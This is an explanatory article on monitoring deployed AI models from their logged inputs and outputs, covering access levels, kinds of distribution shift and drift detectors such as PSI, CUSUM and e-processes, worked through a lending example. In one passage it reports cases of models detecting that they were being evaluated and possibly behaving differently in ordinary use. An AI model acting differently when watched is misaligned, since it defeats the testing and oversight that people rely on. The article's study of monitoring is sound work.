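# Monitoring deployed AI models from their inputs and outputs

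## What a black-box monitor sees, and what can go wrong after release

Monitoring a deployed AI model means measuring how it behaves once people rely on it. The model may be a classifier or risk-scoring model, which turns an input such as a loan application into a number; a language model, which answers in text; or an agent, a language model that also acts by calling software tools. The people responsible for the model often cannot look inside it. A bank that rents a language model from an AI company, for example, sees only the inputs and outputs, and has to judge from those whether the model still works as intended.

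A black-box monitor works from a log with one record for each use. A record normally holds the input, the output, the time, the account that sent the request and the model version. An agent's record also holds its tool calls and what each tool returned, and some products add user feedback such as a rating or a complaint. Most records lack the correct answer. A lender learns whether a borrower repaid months or years after the model scored the loan, and nobody ever checks the answers to many chatbot questions.

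How much of this anyone sees depends on where they stand. For a model that one company hosts and others use over the internet, the usual division looks like this:

| | Model's provider | Business deploying it | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Traffic from all customers, within privacy terms | Its own users' traffic | Its own test queries |
| Model version | Known | The advertised name; a silent update may escape notice | The advertised name at most |
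| Surrounding software | The provider's own filters and settings | Its own instructions, data sources and tools | Little or nothing |
| What happened afterwards | Seldom known | Often known, after a delay | Public reports, surveys |

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how hard it is to combine these partial views. A developer learns how people use its model only if a deployer monitors that use and passes the information on. Activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can lawfully share without consent. Staff sometimes use a private account to ask an AI service work questions, which leaves the employer with no record. Models with openly published weights are even harder to monitor, since anyone can run a copy and there may be no central operator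 to keep a log.

### Levels of access

Black-box access means seeing only a model's inputs and final outputs, and sometimes being able to send it queries. Grey-box access adds scores that the service returns, such as the probability a language model gave to each piece of text it produced. White-box access covers the model's internals: its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), activations (the values the model computes as it processes an input) and gradients (measures of how a small change inside the model would alter its output).

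The borders between these classes vary from paper to paper. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines grey-box access more broadly, to include some internal activations, and adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. It classes fine-tuning (further training on new data) as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. Anyone comparing two audits should therefore check what the auditors could actually do.

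Many language models write out intermediate reasoning steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that these steps can reveal capabilities and risks that the final output does not. Charnock and colleagues list raw chain-of-thought under black-box access, which makes sense because the model emits this text just as it emits the answer. However, a monitor has the raw text only if the provider returns it, and some services return a summary or nothing.

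*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any type of model and allows repeated queries, which would be hard to arrange when auditing a firm's human recruiters. However, Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. The 2024 paper's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice is therefore too strong for current language models.

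### Three kinds of shift

Take a lender that scores loan applications. Write X for the input (income, debts, employment, credit history), f(X) for the model's output, here an estimated probability of default, and Y for the correct answer, here whether the borrower did default. The lender built f on past loans. The joint distribution of inputs and answers in those loans factorises in two equivalent ways:

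P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the chance of default given a particular application, while P(X | Y) describes what the applications of defaulters, and of people who repaid, typically look like. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it meets in use. The standard types, which Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, set out for medical models, differ in which factor moves:

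- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. The lender advertises to students, so more applications arrive with short credit histories, but a given application carries the same risk as before.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. Defaults become more common, while defaulters still look like past defaulters and repayers like past repayers.
- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes. The same application now carries a different risk.

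*Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as an example of concept shift. *DriftSurf* (2020) gives a more specific example. The Covid-19 lockdown put millions of people temporarily out of work, and a model from before the lockdown would have rated them as bad risks, although losing a job no longer indicated the same credit risk. The inputs also changed in this case, whereas Dolin and colleagues define concept shift with the inputs held fixed, a condition that real events often don't meet.

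Covariate shift doesn't change any correct answers, but *Shift Happens* (2021) points out that it can still make a classifier underperform unless the classifier was already optimal. If a lender's old data included few students, its model may have predicted poorly for them, which mattered little until many students applied.

Label shift is less separate from concept shift than the list suggests. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) observes that the literature is often silent about the distributions a definition leaves out, and P(Y | X) under label shift is one of them. When outcomes are uncertain, Bayes' theorem fixes what happens to it: every applicant's odds of default change by the same factor,

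[π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the old default rate and π′ the new one.

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on 134,804 loans made in 2013 through LendingClub, a US online lender, and tested on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate was 15.6% in the earlier group and 23.3% in the later one. If that were pure label shift, each applicant's odds of default would be about 1.64 times what the model predicted, so a score of 10% would mean a risk of about 15%, and a score of 20% a risk of about 29%. The order of applicants would not change. The models did rank applicants about as well as before, but their probabilities no longer matched the actual default rates, and one uniform adjustment to the scores removed much of the mismatch. A lender that monitored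 only the ranking would have missed the problem and continued to misprice loans.

Shoeibi and colleagues nonetheless do not name the cause, because the data do not identify it. An economic downturn that raised everyone's risk equally would produce much the same data. They also tested their procedure by artificially changing the labels. It detected only the larger changes, so it may have missed a subtler change in the relationship between applications and defaults. Default is also a proxy for creditworthiness, which nobody observes directly.

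All of this required knowing who defaulted. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, give a formula that shows what a monitor loses without that knowledge. They measure shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they part. The total shift splits the same way the joint distribution does:

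KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y | X) = KL(Y) + KL(X | Y)

A monitor that sees only inputs can estimate KL(X), which measures change in the input distribution, but not KL(Y | X), which measures concept shift, a change in how the correct output Y depends on the input. Logging the model's outputs does not help, because a fixed model's output f(X) depends only on X.

In lending, the correct answers arrive slowly. *Comment*, a reply on credit scoring to the statistician David Hand, notes that loans which default do so over an extended period after approval, and that the population may drift in the meantime. Even with prompt answers, a lender that only counts mistakes could still miss a change. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) includes a simulation in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the expected error rate stays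 the same.

### Four causes of the same complaint

Suppose the lender's staff report that the scores have become unreliable this quarter. Other software prepares the application X before the model f scores it, and processes the score afterwards, so the staff see post(f(pre(X))). Any of four events could explain the complaint.

The inputs may have changed, as when students began to apply. The correct answers may have changed, so that an application gets the same score as last year but the score is now wrong. The model may have changed, because the lender retrained it or, if it is hosted, because the provider replaced the model behind the endpoint, the address through which customers query it. Or the surrounding software may have changed. For example, an upstream form might now record monthly instead of annual income, or someone might have rewritten a chatbot's standing instructions or tightened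 a filter. Charnock and colleagues note that the software built around an agent can significantly affect performance even when the underlying model is the same.

Rerunning stored inputs helps to narrow down the cause of a change. If the lender feeds in last year's applications and gets different scores, something in the system has changed. If the scores match, the next things to check are the applicants and the economy. This test is less reliable for language models, which can answer the same prompt differently even when nothing has changed, so one mismatch proves little. It is even harder for an outsider to tell a new model from new software. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access hides which subsystems a product contains, and that an auditor cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it.

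The distinction matters because the problems need different fixes. Retraining on recent loans will not repair a broken income field, and may well make the model depend on the faulty values.

### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

A test before release measures how one version of a model performs on one body of data. Dolin and colleagues write performance at time t as a function of both the model and the data distribution at t. A lender's model can perform worse when the data change, even if the lender never alters it. Average scores can also hide a decline confined to one group of patients or borrowers. Yet a review that Dolin and colleagues cite found a plan for surveillance after deployment in only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

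Language models and agents widen the gap between testing and use, because testers work mostly in controlled settings and try only a tiny sample of the things people might type. They also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model, so customers may receive a different version from the one the evaluators examined.

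NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, covers the post-deployment period, which they define as beginning when a system enters "at least partial working operation". They define monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. They cover the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but not wider economic trends or rates of adoption. They started with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, held three workshops in April and May 2025, and extended the review to 87 papers. The workshops drew 33, 26 and 157 people by the report's detailed count, although it also gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme.

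This produced six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure delivers a consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact, including the quality and transparency of outputs. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, compliance monitoring covers laws and standards, and large-scale impacts monitoring covers wide downstream effects, including whether the system promotes human flourishing. Records of inputs and outputs are most directly relevant to functionality and security. They are least useful for large-scale impacts, because conversations do not directly show what happened in the world afterwards.

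Practitioners described trouble at nearly every step of monitoring functionality. They lacked agreed baselines and thresholds for deciding when a deviation calls for action. They asked how to tell when a model has gone stale, and how drift monitoring should work when its findings quickly lead to interventions. Some kinds of decline show up only over a long observation period, so detecting them requires more logging. Getting correct labels was the other large obstacle. The report quotes Dolin and colleagues, who write that labels after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". For a language model, there may be no reliable reference for judging whether an answer is right or wrong.

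These findings list what practitioners find difficult but don't measure how often monitoring fails. The evidence on drift is also thinner than its place in the report suggests. Rao and colleagues focus mainly on generative systems, but the only paper they quote under the heading of drift, by Dolin and colleagues, covers only predictive models and explicitly excludes language models. The literature search ended in June 2025, before much of the recent experience with agents.

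### The monitoring loop

Most monitoring follows the same cycle. It begins with a reference window, a past stretch of data treated as normal. For the lender, this might be the applications and scores from the first six months after launch, provided someone has checked that those months were sound.

The monitor then compares recent data with the reference window using a drift detector, a statistical procedure that computes a number T from the two sets of data and raises an alert if T exceeds a cutoff c. A lower cutoff produces more false alarms, while a higher one misses more real changes and tends to lengthen the detection delay, the time between the start of a problem and the first alert or report of it. Dolin and colleagues distinguish this test for changed data from a second test, which checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ that the user sets in advance. Only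 the second test measures harm to the model's accuracy. It needs correct answers, as does a data test for concept shift, but a test for covariate shift can run on the inputs alone.

After an alert, people investigate which of the four events took place and whom it affects. Dolin and colleagues propose that, once a loss of performance is confirmed, the monitoring team should search for the affected subgroups and collect new labels from them first, so that it doesn't have to label everything.

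How the lender should respond depends on the diagnosis. Shoeibi and colleagues suggest recalibrating the scores when only the base rate or the probability scale has moved, and retraining when the relationship between applications and defaults has changed, though they present this as unvalidated guidance. A faulty software update needs to be repaired or rolled back, and a harmless change in the applicants may need no response. Some organisations have not decided this beforehand. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what the plan was once an anomaly came to light. Whatever the lender does, it then has to choose a new reference window, because the old one describes a system or a population that no longer exists. A detector that still relies on the old window will keep raising alerts about a change the lender has already dealt with.

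## Detecting a change in the stream of inputs and outputs

To build a drift detector, the lender has to choose a reference window, turn each record into numbers, pick a measure of difference and decide how large a difference should raise an alert.

The reference window should be long enough to include ordinary variation. The developers' test data are one candidate, since the lender knows how well the model performed on them. However, if real applicants differ from those in the test data from the start, the detector will raise an alert at launch and keep raising it. Using early live data avoids this problem, but the detector will then treat any fault present at launch as normal.

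A loan application is already a row of numbers and categories. Credit analysts usually group a continuous field such as income into bands. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) recommends monitoring both the bands and the raw values, because incomes can drift for a while before the share of applications in each band changes.

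For free text and images, a separate model called an encoder first turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items. The monitoring team can run the encoder itself, without access to the deployed model's internals. This step discards information, and Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note in *Failing Loudly* that many different inputs can end up with the same reduced form, such as an embedding, which can hide a shift. The team also has to keep the same version of the encoder, since a new one would change the embeddings even if the inputs stayed the same. The same methods work on outputs, such as the lender's scores or the length of a chatbot's answers.

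### Four measures of difference

Suppose the lender sorts applicants by the length of their credit history. In the reference window, 50% had a long history, 30% a medium one and 20% a short one. After the advertising campaign for students, the shares were 40%, 30% and 30%. We write q for a group's old share and p for its new share.

The population stability index (PSI), which banks use widely, adds up one term for each category:

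PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)

Each term is the change in a category's share multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old. No term can be negative, and the total is zero only if no share has changed. In the example the terms are 0.022, 0 and 0.041, so the PSI is about 0.063. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, points out that PSI equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from old to new plus the divergence from new to old.

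The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works on raw values and needs no bands. Let F(x) be the share of cases at or below a value x. The test statistic is the widest gap between the old and new versions of F:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

In the example, D is 0.1. The test handles one field at a time and needs values with a natural order, so it suits income but not the channel through which someone applied.

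Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare many fields, or whole embeddings, at once. It relies on a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two cases are. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, give the standard formula, which in words is:

MMD² = average k within the old data + average k within the new data − 2 × average k between old and new

If nothing has changed, an old case resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero. With the simplest kernel, which scores 1 for two applicants in the same category and 0 otherwise, the example gives 0.38 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.02. The computation grows with the square of the number of cases, and the choice of kernel determines which changes the test can find.

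In a classifier two-sample test, the team labels every case "old" or "new", trains a classifier on half of them to tell the two apart, and measures its accuracy on the other half. With equal numbers of each, accuracy reliably above 50% means the data have changed. The best possible classifier in the example would guess "new" for short histories and "old" for long ones, and would be right 55% of the time. Luck could easily produce that result on 100 held-out cases, but on 2,000 it would be about 4.5 standard deviations above chance. Investigators can start with the cases the classifier most confidently labels "new", which show what the unfamiliar data look like.

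### A certain change can be a small one

Du Pisanie and colleagues report a rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* sets the upper threshold at 0.2. The lender's PSI of 0.063 would not trigger an alert under either version.

A chi-square test can give a very different result from the PSI because it takes the number of cases into account. It compares the number of cases observed in each category (O) with the number expected under the old shares (E), and adds up (O − E)² / E. With 10,000 new applications, the lender expects 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 and observes 4,000, 3,000 and 3,000. The total is 200 + 0 + 500 = 700. If the old shares still held, the total would exceed 6 only about one time in 20, so the mix of applicants has almost certainly changed. With 50 applications in the same proportions, the PSI would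 still be 0.063, but the chi-square total would be only 3.5, which is unremarkable.

The chi-square test measures how strong the evidence of a change is, whereas PSI measures how large the change appears to be. Du Pisanie and colleagues illustrate the problem with relying only on significance using a bank whose share of male clients moves from 50% to 50.5%. With samples of 100,000, a KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, though few credit analysts would want an alert for such a small change. More generally, Liu and Gandy point out that a test of exact equality will in practice always reject once there is enough data, because no two real populations are identical.

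A fixed PSI alert line has the opposite weakness, because it produces false alarms when there are few new cases. If nothing has changed and the reference is large, PSI multiplied by the number of new cases roughly follows a chi-square distribution. With ten bands and 50 new cases, sampling noise alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on US census records, with every daily batch drawn from the reference data and the alert line set at 0.2. PSI raised an alert on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, on fewer than two with 200, and on almost none with 300 or more. PSI also becomes infinite if a category is empty.

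A team can combine the two approaches by using a cutoff that fits the batch size and also requiring a minimum size of change. To set the cutoff, du Pisanie and colleagues simulate many batches from the old shares, compute the PSI of each and take the 95th percentile. For the minimum, they propose an effect-size measure with a suggested threshold of 0.1. The lender's example scores 0.15 on this measure, so one convention flags a change that another does not. This gives the lender good reason to choose a threshold based on what a shift in applicants would cost it.

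Liu and Gandy's equivalence tests start from the assumption that the two distributions differ by at least a preset margin, and reject it only if there is enough evidence that the difference is smaller. A lender could use such a test to certify that its applicants have not materially changed. An ordinary test can't establish this, because it may fail to detect a change simply because the sample is small. One version of the equivalence test wrongly certified equivalence too often when the margin was small. A version based on resampling kept the error rate under control but needed more data to reach a conclusion.

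### How many cases the tests need

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. They altered the test images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing many examples of one class. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or all of the images. The detectors received between 10 and 10,000 images, and they ran each experiment on five random splits of the data.

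The best method applied a KS test to each of an image classifier's class probabilities, which requires grey-box access. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. A chi-square test on the classifier's final labels, the only classifier output available to a black-box monitor, detected 22%, 46% and 57% at the same sample sizes. The classifier two-sample test did about as badly as the label-based test on 100 images but reached 67% on 10,000. MMD worked best when an encoder first reduced each image to 32 numbers, detecting 61% of shifts from 1,000 images.

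Detection depended heavily on the fraction of images affected. When only 10% had changed, the best method detected a quarter of the shifts from 100 images and about half from 1,000. It also detected a difference between the official training and test sets of the digit collection, which researchers had long treated as a random split. The difference was real, as the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, but it did not harm the classifier's performance.

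These results come from single batches of artificially altered images. Rabanser and colleagues left continuously arriving data to future work, but almost every deployed model receives data this way.

### Why daily testing produces false alarms

A test at the 5% significance level raises a false alarm on about one batch in 20 when nothing has changed. If the lender runs it daily, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If the lender tests 14 unrelated fields separately each day, it should expect at least one false alarm on about half of days. Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test designed for one fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm on an endless stream, however stable the model is.

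*Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect in systems where a judge model, a language model that grades another model's outputs, may itself change over time. One detector, which the paper calls the industry standard, repeated an ordinary significance test on a rolling window after every observation. It raised false alarms on 75% of the drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. On streams with a change, some of its apparent detections came before the change.

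The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 14 fields over 30 days, each of the 420 tests would use a level of about 0.0001. This makes small shifts much harder to detect, and the correction can't be applied to a stream with no planned end. Singh reports that it substantially reduced false alarms for KS and MMD. But the paper's detailed tables give the same counts with and without it, so the study is better evidence about PSI than about the correction.

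False alarms also distort comparisons between detectors, because a detector that fires constantly catches every real change quickly. *What Changed?* (2026) therefore runs each detector twice, once at its default settings and once after adjusting it to give no false alarms on data without drift.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

Testing each day separately also ignores the evidence from earlier days. CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead.

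Suppose the lender receives 100 applications a day, of which 20% normally come from people with short credit histories. Chance alone gives the daily share a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Let z be the day's share minus 20%, divided by those 4 points. The total S starts at zero, and each day the monitor computes

S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + z − k)

and raises an alert if S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k pulls the total back towards zero on ordinary days. A common choice is half the size of the shift worth catching. The floor at zero prevents a long quiet period from offsetting a later rise.

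Suppose k = 0.5, h = 5, and the shares over eight days are 26%, 22%, 27%, 23%, 25%, 21%, 28% and 26%. The running total is then 1.0, 1.0, 2.25, 2.5, 3.25, 3.0, 4.5 and 5.5, so the monitor raises an alert on the eighth day, when the total passes h. A rule that raises an alert only when a single day is more than three standard deviations above normal would not have raised one, because no day's share was above 32%.

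If the daily shares are roughly normally distributed, this CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 930 days on average and detects a lasting rise to 24% after about 10 days. The single-day rule raises a false alarm about every 740 days and takes about 44 days to detect the same rise. Lowering h to 4 would cut CUSUM's delay to about 8 days but increase false alarms to about one every 340 days.

With k = 0.5, which is 2 points here, the total climbs steadily only if the share rises by more than 2 points, so a smaller rise may go unnoticed for a long time. Detecting a fall requires a second total. The lender also has to know the normal share accurately, because an error of a point or two in the baseline would have the same effect as a small permanent shift.

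### Monitors that a team can check at any time

CUSUM controls the average rate of false alarms. Another family of methods limits the probability of *ever* raising one, even if the team checks the results every hour and decides each time whether to continue. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea in terms of betting.

A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. For each new case, the monitor computes how unusual it is and ranks it among the reference cases. The result p is roughly the fraction of cases at least as unusual, so a very strange case gets a p near zero. If nothing has changed, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Before seeing p, the gambler chooses ε from −1, 0 and 1, and her money is then multiplied by

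1 + ε(p − 0.5)

With ε = −1 she is betting on strange cases. A p of 0.02 multiplies her money by 1.48, and a p of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor over all values of p is exactly 1, so if nothing has changed, the game is fair and her fortune is what mathematicians call a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that her money ever reaches c units is then at most 1/c. A monitor that raises an alert at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over its whole life.

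An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed, so a large value is evidence of a change. An e-process, such as the gambler's fortune, is a running version that remains valid whenever the team decides to stop. In the experiments in *Who Drifted*, an e-process raised false alarms on 3% of the streams without drift and detected between 83% and 100% of the changes, depending on the dataset and the kind of change.

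*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the expected detection delay as ln(1/α) / μ, where α is the permitted false-alarm probability and μ is the average evidence each observation adds, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. With α = 1% and μ = 0.05, the expected delay is about 92 observations. For the lender's rise from 20% to 24%, μ is only about 0.0048, so the expected delay at the same α is about 960 applications, or ten days.

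That figure assumes that the gambler bet on exactly this rise and that it began on the first day. If she has been losing small bets for a year, she has little money left when the change happens. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this problem by adding up the fortunes of many gamblers, with a new one starting at each moment. Its guarantee is weaker because it covers the average time to a false alarm rather than the chance of ever having one.

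Prinster and colleagues developed WATCH because an ordinary betting monitor reacts to any change, including harmless ones. WATCH estimates how the mix of inputs has shifted and reweights the reference cases to match. It raises an alert if the new data still don't fit, either because the relationship between inputs and answers has changed or because the inputs have moved too far for reweighting to work. In a test on a medical-spending survey, they altered the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases and repeated this 200 times. WATCH raised no alert, but the ordinary monitor did, even though the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time.

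In three datasets with simulated concept shift, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect the shift, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for an earlier betting method that tracked the model's errors directly. The ordinary betting monitor was just as fast as WATCH, so the benefit of reweighting is fewer unnecessary alerts. A later revision of the paper added a missing condition to its main theorem but did not change the experiments.

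The lender's main difficulty is that WATCH needs the correct answer for every case. If defaults take a year to appear, the alert will take a year too. Another monitor in the same system uses only inputs, so it could work immediately, but it cannot detect concept shift.

### When today's data resemble yesterday's

Ville's inequality holds for these monitors only if the data are exchangeable, which means that any order of the cases would have been equally likely. Real streams often violate this, because a warm hour usually follows another warm hour and a busy Monday resembles the previous Monday.

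Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested such a monitor on five streams of real measurements, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. The monitor checked the errors of a small program that continually corrected a forecasting model. At most about 7 of the 135 runs should have raised an alarm if the guarantee had applied, but all 135 did. On artificial exchangeable data, no more than 1 run in 60 raised an alarm, which suggests that the monitor worked correctly. Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM versions also raised alarms in every run on the real streams.

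Some of those alarms may have been justified, since nobody had established that the real streams were free of drift. But drift is unlikely to explain all of them. When Han and Qu ran the complete system on artificial data with a regular pattern and random noise but no drift, all 60 runs raised an alarm. The system's errors were therefore not exchangeable even when the data had no drift, although the experiment did not show which part of the system was responsible.

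The alarms also made the forecasts worse, because each one triggered a stronger correction. During one episode in the weather data, repeated alarms kept the stronger correction on, and the forecasting error rose to 12 times what it was without the monitor. Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims such a guarantee also publish how often the monitor fires on clean data. A lender could do something similar by running the monitor on data from a past period that its staff believe was stable and counting the alerts.

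### Seasons, slow drift and small groups

Many businesses have regular cycles. If the lender's reference window covers January to June, applications for Christmas loans in December will look like drift every year. Dolin and colleagues give a medical example, seasonal flu, where the share of patients with the disease rises and falls. The lender can compare December with the previous December, or subtract the usual seasonal pattern before testing. Both methods require at least a year of data, and the first will also pick up any lasting change since last year.

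A sliding reference, such as the previous month, adapts to gradual change automatically, so a monitor that uses one could miss a complete change in the lender's customers if it happened slowly enough. Suppose the lender's shares move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30% over ten months, by one percentage point a month. Each month's PSI against the month before is below 0.001, while the PSI against the original window reaches 0.063. Running a second monitor against a fixed window covers this case, though the fixed window will eventually be so old that a difference from it means little.

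After confirming a change, the team needs a new reference. *What Changed?* builds one from the data after the change and starts a new e-process, whose false-alarm guarantee applies only until the next reset. To limit false alarms over the monitor's whole life, the team has to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the successive periods, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. An alert comes later than the change that caused it, so a reference that starts at the alert would leave out some of the new data. Farran's monitor separately estimates when the change began, which also helps staff work out which decisions the change affected.

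Averages can easily hide a change that affects only a small group. Suppose that 4% of the lender's applications come through a partner's app, and an update makes the app send monthly income instead of annual income. All of the app's applicants drop into the lowest of three income bands. If the bands previously held 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants, both in the app and elsewhere, the share in the lowest band rises from 20% to about 23% and the overall PSI is about 0.006. The lender would see nothing unusual, although every application from the app has the wrong income. Farran found a similar weakness in a sequential monitor, which took much longer to detect changes that affected only part of the range of inputs.

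A separate monitor for the app would find the fault almost immediately. At four applications a day, the chance that all eight from two days fall into the lowest band is normally about 1 in 390,000. However, the lender doesn't know in advance which group will have a problem, and monitoring hundreds of groups again causes false alarms through repeated testing. Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false. These methods let the lender monitor many groups if it accepts that a known proportion of its investigations will find nothing.

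## Telling harmful shift from harmless shift without labels

A drift detector can correctly report a change that doesn't make the model's predictions worse. If more of a lender's applicants have short credit histories but the model predicts as well as before, staff who investigate or retrain have wasted their time. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call such shifts benign. They argue that a monitor should raise an alert only when the model's expected loss, such as its error rate, has risen by more than a set tolerance. Because correct answers arrive so late in lending, several methods try to detect harmful shifts without them.

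### What the log cannot show

Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications a month, and the model either flags each one as a likely default or clears it. The economy then changes in a way that affects who defaults but not who applies:

| | 200 flagged applications | 800 cleared applications | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 180 default, 20 repay | 30 default, 770 repay | 50 (5%) |
| After | 100 default, 100 repay | 300 default, 500 repay | 400 (40%) |

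The log has the same mix of incomes, debts and credit histories in both months, and the same 200 flags. Anything the lender computes from it is a function of X and f(X), which have the same distribution before and after, so the result also has the same distribution. A detector that raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary months will therefore raise an alert in only 1% of the bad months. Even with more data or a better detector, the alert rate in bad months would still equal the false alarm rate.

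*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that labels from the old data are not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data. Even if we know the exact distribution of the old inputs and answers, and of the new inputs, we also need these distributions, together with some assumption about the shift, to leave only one possible P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given an input, for the new data. Every label-free estimate of accuracy therefore depends on an assumption, which may be unstated.

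### Two assumptions that make an estimate possible

Under covariate shift, the lender can estimate the model's current error rate from its old labelled loans by weighting each kind of applicant by its new share divided by its old share. Suppose the model was wrong about 4% of applicants with long credit histories, 5% of those with medium ones and 12% of those with short ones. With the original shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the overall error rate was 5.9%. After the student campaign, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, so the weights are 0.8, 1 and 1.5, and the estimated error rate is 6.7%. The chi-square test on 10,000 applications detected this shift with near certainty, but the estimated error rate rose by only 0.8 percentage points.

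This method needs only black-box access and old labels. It fails if the new applicants include a kind missing from the old data, because the lender then has no examples of that kind to reweight. It also fails if the same application now carries a different risk. Dolin and colleagues point out that the lender usually cannot verify the assumption of unchanged risk without a separate test.

Under label shift, the lender can work out the new default rate from the share of applications the model flags. Suppose that on old loans the model flagged 90% of the people who defaulted (its sensitivity) and cleared 80% of those who repaid (its specificity). Both rates depend only on what defaulters and repayers look like, which label shift leaves unchanged. If π is the share of applicants who will default, the share flagged is

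q = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π)

This month the model flagged 34%, so

π = (0.34 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.2

The lender should expect 20% of applicants to default, not 34%. With more than two classes, the rates form a table called a confusion matrix, and the lender solves one equation per class. The method uses only the model's final answers, so it also works with black-box access.

Dividing by 0.7 magnifies sampling noise. With 1,000 applications, the estimate of 20% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, even if the lender knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. For a weak model with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the divisor would be 0.1 and the margin about 30 points. If the model flagged only 15% of a large batch, the formula would give a negative default rate, which is impossible, so the lender would know that label shift alone could not explain the data.

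Usually there is no such warning. Suppose the old default rate was 10%, so the model used to flag 27% of applications, and suppose for simplicity that the lender can learn nothing about risk from an application beyond whether the model flags it. If the rise to 34% is label shift, defaults have doubled to 20% and the error rate has fallen slightly, from 19% to 18%. If it is covariate shift, a flagged applicant still has a one-in-three chance of defaulting, so defaults have risen only to about 12%, but the error rate has risen to about 24%. Garg and colleagues give a similar example to show that no single method can be right in both cases. The lender has to decide which shift to assume using outside knowledge, such as news of a recession or a new advertising campaign.

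Label shift may be harmful despite the lower error rate. The model now misses 20 defaulters per 1,000 applicants instead of 10, and a missed default probably costs more than a needless flag. Whether a shift is harmful depends on which loss the lender measures.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

With grey-box access, the monitor also has the probability the model assigned to each answer. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average of these probabilities. It is reliable only if the model is calibrated on the new data, meaning, for example, that answers given a probability of 90% are right 90% of the time. Garg and colleagues note that models calibrated on old data seldom stay calibrated on new data.

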